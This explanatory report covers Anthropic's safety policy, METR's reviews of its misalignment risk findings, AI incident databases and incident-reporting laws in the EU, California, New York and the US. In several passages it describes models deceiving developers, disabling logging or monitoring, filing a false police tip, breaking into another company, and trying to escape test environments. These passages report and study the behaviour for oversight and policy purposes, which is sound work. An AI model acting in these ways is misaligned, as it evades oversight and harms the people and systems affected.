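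A company can also keep its ambitious promises separate from its enforceable ones. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" to cover dangers such as existential threats, and the company uses SB 53's definition only in separate compliance documents. An incident that killed 60 people could meet the legal definition and still be far smaller than the dangers the main policy covers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised this arrangement in October 2026. He argued that the compliance framework is weaker than the main policy and contains nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses only internally, while the main policy no longer includes the promise to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary of his reply. SB 53 does require a company's framework to describe its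 approach to internal use, but a company can meet that requirement even if the approach is weak.

Some lapses are known because Anthropic disclosed them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several from August 2026, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. These are not necessarily breaches of Anthropic's policy, which lets the company depart from its described practices as long as it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations. Allowing such departures encourages candour but also makes the policy hard to break.

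### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, has done this repeatedly for Anthropic. Its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered a February 2026 report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) published a second version of that review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

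Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend, pose a low risk of catastrophe. It bases this on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

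Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mostly for a different reason. They put more weight on the models' limited abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

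The doubt about the methods limits how much a favourable report should reassure readers. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a reader initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's process would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high, a "low" report should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 6.6%. The other reason for agreement, the models' limited abilities, will also stop applying as the models improve.

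This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked an argument whose evidence Anthropic had selected. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the text but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR saw much more evidence when it reviewed automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot follow most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on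 the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it.

So greater access improved METR's knowledge more than the public's. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least tell where they are relying on trust. METR's access has since grown. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began in October to give six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

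The month before, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning in print more than once, which is some evidence that it has not been captured. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR cannot stop a release.

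### Should companies write the rules at all?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, defends the law on the grounds that the people who build frontier models know most about them. Under this approach, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the claims, and lawmakers learn what a stricter rule would need to contain. The American Enterprise Institute also favours starting with mandatory transparency, because more detailed rules would soon be out of date. Anthropic's experience supports this argument. The company revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July as problems came up, whereas a legislature would probably still have been considering the first draft.

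Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that AI can be built responsibly and so raises the standard for the industry. Three sets of laws were modeled on company frameworks, which is decent evidence that the strategy works. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework is evidence against it, because Anthropic said it made the change because it could not rely on competitors to follow. If a company that wants strict rules thinks it cannot keep them unless its competitors do too, a company that cares less is unlikely to adopt them voluntarily.

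Verification is the weakest part of the arrangement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on behavioural tests only because it was trained to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is too early to send auditors into companies, and that companies should first publish enough evidence for outside researchers to work out a standard. Ziosi and colleagues are more optimistic about checking company claims, though they too want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

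Anthropic's own policy describes third-party oversight of all relevant developers, rather than self-regulation, as the best long-term solution. The third parties would decide which companies have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not require a developer to get anyone's approval of its safety case before it releases a model.

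## What counts as an AI incident, and what do the public records show?

Some of the best evidence about an AI system after its release comes from its failures. Three public records collect these from around the world: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Each uses its own definition of an incident, so an event can appear in one record but not another. None of the definitions has legal force, and the law requires companies to report a narrower set of events.

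### Does harm that never happened count?

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to someone's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or certain legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm an AI hazard.

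The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a near harm as an event in which the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have hurt someone, but something outside the system stopped it. It is a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked. The database classifies dangers that have not yet produced a harm or near harm event separately, as issues.

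AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers sudden disruptions, losses and crises that have come to public attention and that caused or could have caused harm. It excludes events that stay private.

In a hypothetical case, a man with back pain asks a chatbot how many painkillers he can take in a day, and it gives a dose that could destroy his liver. The case's classification in each record would depend on what happens next.

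| What happens next | OECD | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doubts the answer, ignores it and tells nobody | Hazard | Issue or product error | Nothing, since it never becomes public |
| He ignores it but posts a screenshot, and newspapers pick it up | Hazard | Probably still an issue | Possibly an incident |
| He is about to take the tablets when a pharmacist stops him | Hazard | Incident (near harm) | Possibly an incident, if it becomes public |
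| He takes the tablets and ends up in hospital | Incident | Incident | Incident, if it becomes public |

The AI Incident Database treats the first and third rows a little awkwardly. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error. But the man's own doubt kept him out of hospital in the first row, just as the pharmacist's warning did in the third, and both were independent of the chatbot. The difference seems to be that in the third row he had started to act on the answer.

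The chatbot made the same mistake in all four rows, which is the best argument for recording the harmless cases too. The argument against recording them is that there may be too many. If a chatbot answered 10 million medical questions a day and one answer in 100,000 was dangerous, it would create 100 hazards a day, and few people besides those who asked would know about them. Editors could not record them all, and the few posted online would be an unrepresentative sample.

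A record can also include both harm that occurred and harm that may occur, and label each. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates the two so that researchers can track either one. This distinction is harder to apply to intangible harms than to physical injuries. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) found it inherently difficult to know whether an intangible harm had happened or was only possible. One of their examples is a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say which viewers this harmed, if any, though it may have harmed society.

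### When is it one incident?

Even when the harm is obvious, someone has to decide how many incidents there were. The AI Incident Database distinguishes a *report*, which is a source document such as a news article, from the *incident* it describes. In one entry, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One article's headline mentions the 54 Amazon workers who needed treatment and another's mentions the 24 who went to hospital, but both articles belong to the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, an average of almost five reports per incident. Editors match reports to incidents by hand, and Russo and colleagues warn that the editors' subjective judgements can introduce inconsistencies.

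Some events are hard to divide into incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The AI Incident Database records the scandal as one incident, although Paeth and colleagues point out that the harm to each family could count as one. They also could not tell when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. A single fake video of a politician can also count as one incident, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of total harm.

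The database classifies repeated failures as *variants*, meaning separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Editors can still give a repeat its own entry if merging it would hide something important, such as a different location or official response.

### Sorting incidents by cause or by harm

Researchers use taxonomies, or sets of categories, to find patterns among incidents. Two of the main taxonomies sort incidents by cause. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers what the system was for, what technology it used, and what technical fault led to the harm. News articles often leave out the technical details, so annotators mark each answer as "known" or "potential". The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository is simpler and records whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before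 or after deployment.

The other two taxonomies sort by harm. CSET's taxonomy separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, then divides both into types such as financial loss. MIT's domain taxonomy has seven broad domains and 24 subdomains.

If the man in the example goes to hospital, a GMF annotator might enter question answering as the goal, a large language model as the method, and poor training data as a potential failure. Under MIT's causal taxonomy, the AI caused the harm unintentionally, after deployment. CSET would classify it as tangible harm to physical health. In MIT's domain taxonomy, the case could reasonably go under misinformation, overreliance on AI, or a lack of capability.

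Sidhu and colleagues consider such overlap less serious than the disagreement over definitions. Taxonomies answer different questions, so a database can use several at once, whereas a definition can determine who has a legal duty. A bigger practical problem is that most incidents haven't been labeled under each taxonomy. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, the database had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, so statistics based on either covered at most a little more than a quarter of the incidents. GMF is also of little use when AI works as its user intended, as in a deepfake scam that uses AI to imitate a real person.

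Language models can now do much of the labelling. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses one to classify the AI Incident Database's reports under both MIT taxonomies, score the severity of each incident across ten kinds of harm and suggest possible causes. This solves the coverage problem but not the lack of technical information, since the model relies on the same news articles.

### How the records are built, and their latest counts

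Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that humans review all submissions, and that both humans and machines classify them. The editors check that a specific event caused or nearly caused harm. They leave the event out if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

AIAAIC also reviews submissions from the public. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes news and trade media as the main source for both databases. AIAAIC has the broader scope, including job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found entries on ChatGPT producing gibberish and on scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. In their view, the journal case does not meet the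 OECD's definition of an incident.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the group gets the most common label. If two articles about an injury focus on what might happen next and only one describes the injury, the monitor can classify the incident as a hazard. A model then compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and decides whether to merge them.

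| Record | Who decides what goes in | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | 362 incidents in 2025; 6,173 reports in total by May 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Human reviewers | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues by September 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 19,533 incidents and hazards by early December 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's editors | No separate collection |

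The AIAAIC figures come from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the security blog RockCyber, the annual number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, after rising 56% the year before. Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, according to Voice&Data. The two counts may have been made on different dates, as editors can add incidents long after they happen.

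Deepfakes were the most common factor in Cybernews's tally. They remained prominent in the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April 2026. The roundup also noted a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that take actions through other software.

The OECD's total is growing much faster. It rose from about 18,935, when the newest entry was dated 10 November 2026, to about 19,533, when the newest was dated 1 December. That increase of roughly 600 in three weeks is well above the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025. The OECD's figure includes hazards, some of which are not events in the ordinary sense. The entry from 1 December, for example, is headlined "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI". The AI Incident Database normally excludes forecasts.

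The OECD also reports that press coverage of AI incidents has grown, but more slowly than coverage of AI in general, so incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes, some with a growing share, some with a shrinking share and some that come and go. The coverage is a useful measure of what journalists pay attention to, which may not match what harms people most.

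### Why the counts are not rates

Judging whether AI is becoming safer requires knowing how much it is used as well as how many incidents occur. If robotaxis crash 10 times in a million miles one year and 25 times in five million miles the next, the number of crashes has risen to two and a half times what it was, but the rate has halved. McGregor describes self-driving cars as more widely deployed but safer per mile. Chatbot use has no agreed measure comparable to miles driven. The 55% rise in 2025 is consistent with AI becoming safer if use grew by more than 55%, and with it becoming more dangerous if use grew by less. McGregor and colleagues are working on a method that would identify whether harm and exposure are each rising or falling, without putting an exact number on either.

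Comparisons between companies have the same flaw. In Agarwal and Nene's data from May 2024, Tesla had deployed the AI in 39 of the AI Incident Database's incidents and the robotaxi company Cruise in 12. Tesla had sold millions of cars while Cruise ran a small fleet, so these counts do not show that Cruise was safer.

Press attention distorts the counts further. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, noted that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or sensational. If journalists covered 2% of harmful events one year and 4% the next, the count would double without any extra harm. The count could also fall while harm rose, if deepfake scams became too common for journalists to report.

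Duplicates especially inflate the OECD's figures. Its monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a chatbot injures someone in March, the family sues in June and a court rules in November, the monitor could count three incidents. The AI Incident Database's editors would attach all the articles to one incident. The OECD's method therefore tends to give extra weight to harms that lead to lawsuits, unless its merging step catches the duplicates.

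The records also lean heavily towards the English-speaking world. Agarwal and Nene found that the United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents and India for 2.3%. *The Guardian* supplied more of the AI Incident Database's reports than any other outlet, and four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. A few more volunteers who read Hindi or Portuguese could noticeably change where AI harm appears to occur. According to the database's own roundup, scams often imitate someone local people trust, so English-language coverage can miss how they work elsewhere.

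Some harms also go unnoticed. If a hiring tool wrongly marks down one applicant in twenty, each of them sees only a rejection, which most applicants get anyway. Someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to find the error, and the employer may have no reason to look. Atherton and McGregor accept that harms inside private organisations, or in routine administration, may be underrepresented. They warn against treating a lack of records as evidence that a sector or country has no incidents.

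### How do operators detect failures?

Companies that run AI systems can see much more than journalists can. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated monitoring. Fast filters screen what users type and what the model answers, slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine anything suspicious, and periodic reviews of stored logs are meant to catch what both missed. More sensitive monitors catch more failures but raise more false alarms. On a service with 50 million conversations a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would give staff 5,000 false alarms to check daily.

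The best evidence on how well such monitoring works comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, but only 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. About 11.0% of the monitors' alarms on generative AI were false, compared with 3.8% on the other services.

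One reason is that many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for ordinary software. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would not raise an alarm if a chatbot recommended a lethal dose, because the call itself would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones who noticed invalid answers. Another reason is that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. The monitoring may well have improved since 2024.

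People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of these events, but most of the events were not AI incidents in the sense used by the public records. Among the severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% a failed deployment, and only 14.5% bad output, including faulty content filters. The AI Incident Database normally leaves out slow or unavailable services. The share reported by people could be higher for harmful answers, because conventional monitors handle those failures worst.

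Operators also have a better chance of finding the cause. Chen and colleagues describe worn-out processors that made a model produce gibberish, but a wrong setting, a software bug or misuse can also lead to unexpected output. A newspaper reader cannot tell which of these caused the gibberish. An operator that kept poor logs may not know either. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even where reporting is compulsory.

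### What can the records support?

Public records are good evidence that a type of failure happens at all, and a single well-documented case can be enough. Lawyers have filed court documents containing citations that an AI invented, and the database has an entry on AI-generated errors in an emergency bankruptcy motion from the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A company that sells legal drafting software can no longer plausibly call this failure unforeseeable, and should test for it before release.

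The records can also help people decide what to worry about. The AI Incident Database has a checklist, built on GMF, that lets users find past incidents by a system's goal, method or type of failure. A hospital considering a triage tool could use it to find out what went wrong with similar tools elsewhere. The cluster of agent incidents in early 2026 deserves a closer look, even though the database doesn't show how common such incidents are.

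The records cannot show which company's AI is safest, whether AI is more dangerous than it was last year, or whether a new law has reduced harm. Suppose a country began requiring companies to disclose incidents and the number of recorded incidents doubled. The law might be failing, or it might be revealing harms that had previously gone unreported. To tell which, a regulator would need data on how much people used the systems and reports that did not depend on news coverage.

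## Who must report what, to whom, and how fast?

Regulators can require companies to report incidents rather than depend on journalists to uncover them. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring this, though New York's applies only from January 2027 and the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. The US federal government has issued demands and voluntary guidance but has no general statute.

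| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed in practice) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; in the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Authorities must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
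| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | The department decides what to share with other agencies | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
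| US federal practices | Organisations that train or test advanced AI agents | Control incident or near miss | NIST, NSA and CISA | None in law | None specific to AI | None |

### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider must do so immediately after it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

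- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's interests in several countries
- 10 days for a death, where the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for other breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights

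A failed power grid has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, presumably because the failure can spread and the authorities may still be able to contain it.

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately, even if it hasn't acted.

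Some of the most dangerous systems are largely exempt from Article 73, because other EU laws already require reports about them. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The hospital's triage tool is probably in this group. If it under-rated a heart attack and the patient died, the provider would report the death under medical device rules. The provider might have to report under the AI Act if the tool consistently under-rated patients who speak through an interpreter. Similar limits apply to some other high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties.

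### Has Article 73 started to apply?

The AI Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for its duties on high-risk systems, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still displays that date. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

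It is less clear whether the Omnibus changed the date of Article 73 itself. The Commission's proposal delayed the sections that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. If the final amendment kept that structure, Article 73 has applied since August but does not yet cover any systems, because the rules that make a system "high-risk" are not yet in force. Either way, a provider of hiring software would not yet have to report incidents under Article 73.

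The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The draft clarifies definitions, gives examples and explains how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Providers should check whether a final version has replaced the draft before they build procedures around it.

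### The EU's rule for the most capable models

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the same limits as Article 73: 2 days for incidents involving infrastructure, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. It also lists 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.

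The extra category matters because stolen weights might not hurt anyone for months, if ever. If a theft had to be reported only after it led to an injury, the authorities would learn of it too late to prevent that injury.

A company that has not signed the Code must still report, and the Commission can still fine it if it does not. The company must decide for itself how long "undue delay" is, and it may have to defend that decision.

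The Code requires the company's first report to cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses. So the AI Office may learn of a near miss as background to a harmful incident, but the Code does not require companies to report near misses on their own.

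According to the law firm act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than a safe harbour, because the Commission can still use what it learns to start an investigation. The firm also says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

### California's four triggers

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

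The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

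Stolen weights and loss of control therefore count only if somebody is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to California under the first trigger until the theft led to an injury. An AI agent could break into another company's computers without meeting the third trigger. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to California officials, a 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold.

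Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, also lists loss of property under the third trigger, but the enacted definition mentions only death and bodily injury. This difference matters because most of the damage an escaped agent does to a computer network would be property damage.

A catastrophe that causes no deaths or injuries qualifies only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, not counting any fall in share value. A cyberattack that an AI system carried out on its own would not meet this trigger if it caused $900 million in damage and hurt no one.

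Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, so it is the state's best chance of an early warning. It is also the hardest to apply. Suppose a model switches off a logging tool while fixing code, then tells the engineers that the logs are complete. The developer has to decide whether this was deception or an error, and then whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. One company might report the episode, while another might sincerely conclude that the missing logs did not materially raise the risk of 50 deaths.

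### What happens to a report in California?

The initial report can be short. The developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on the legal research site CounselStack. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but this section of the law doesn't require it to investigate the cause or send updates.

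Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from anyone else. Large developers must also use the portal to send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

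Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. There are few frontier developers, so the office may have to leave out a lot to prevent readers from guessing which company an incident involved.

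Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fine for failing to do so applies only to developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

SB 53 also lets developers opt to follow a designated federal reporting standard instead of its own. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that opts in but fails to meet the federal standard violates California law, so designation could make even voluntary federal guidance enforceable against the companies that choose it.

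### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four triggers, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot wait to finish its investigation before reporting. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as in California.

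Reports go to New York's Department of Financial Services, which decides which other agencies to share them with. Gluck points out that New York lets its regulators write detailed rules, whereas California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update its definitions. Fines under the New York law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing academic research.

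Illinois approved a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), groups it with the California and New York laws, with one large difference. Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to use outside evaluators. Its reporting deadline and triggers may also differ from those of California and New York.

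### One incident, four deadlines

A hypothetical case makes the deadlines easier to compare. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a frontier developer learns that one of its agents has escaped its control and irreversibly damaged a European water utility's control systems. The accident also injured a technician. The developer has signed the Code of Practice, and people in New York use the agent's underlying model.

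If the agent is still active and could injure more people, the developer has until noon on Tuesday to tell an appropriate authority. The AI Office must have an initial report by Wednesday 3 March, because the limit for critical infrastructure is two days. New York's report is due by noon on Thursday. California's is due on Tuesday 16 March, nearly two weeks after the EU's.

If the technician had been unhurt and nobody else had been in danger, the EU deadline would be the same, but the developer would not have to report the incident to New York or California unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk or the damage was great enough to count as a catastrophe.

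All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. If it had failed to notice the agent until June, the state deadlines would have moved to June too. This is a weakness, since a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case disclosed by Anthropic in which a model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company did not detect it until late September.

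### What does US federal law require?

No federal statute requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September, found that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. Other laws apply to some of the consequences:

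- A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- All 50 states require companies to notify people of breaches that expose certain personal data.
- Federal laws add similar duties for some companies in sectors such as healthcare and finance.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its AI.

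These laws deal with investors, privacy and honest marketing, so they cover an AI incident only when it affects one of those. They also exclude many companies. For example, the four-day rule doesn't apply to privately held developers, however serious the incident.

Another federal rule has been pending since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It would require operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was not finalized in September and was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

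Once in force, the rule will require the organisation under attack to report the incident. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, the company would have to report the break-in, but the agent's developer would not. The company might not know that the intruder was an AI.

### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, three federal agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The document lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, and defines a type of incident that most older laws do not mention.

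A *control incident* happens when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set to define the agents' task or ensure human oversight. These measures can be explicit or implicit, so an agent's email to the police can count even if the operator never wrote down "do not email the police". An incident can also count if it affects no one outside the company.

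"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies do not treat the result as primarily a control incident. This separates failures of the model from attacks on it, and the two have different remedies. Investigators may need good logs to tell them apart.

A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to leave its test environment through a connection that an engineer happened to have closed that morning.

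The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that hacks another company causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

The NSA's press release (2026) described control incidents differently from the joint document, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed laboratory could still have caused a control incident under the joint document, but a company that read only the press release might not record it.

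The definitions in the various rules lead to quite different results:

| Event | California and New York | EU Code of Practice | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident |
| An uninstructed agent breaks into another company; nobody is hurt | Reportable only if it meets the deception or catastrophe trigger | Reportable within 5 days if the breach is serious | Control incident |
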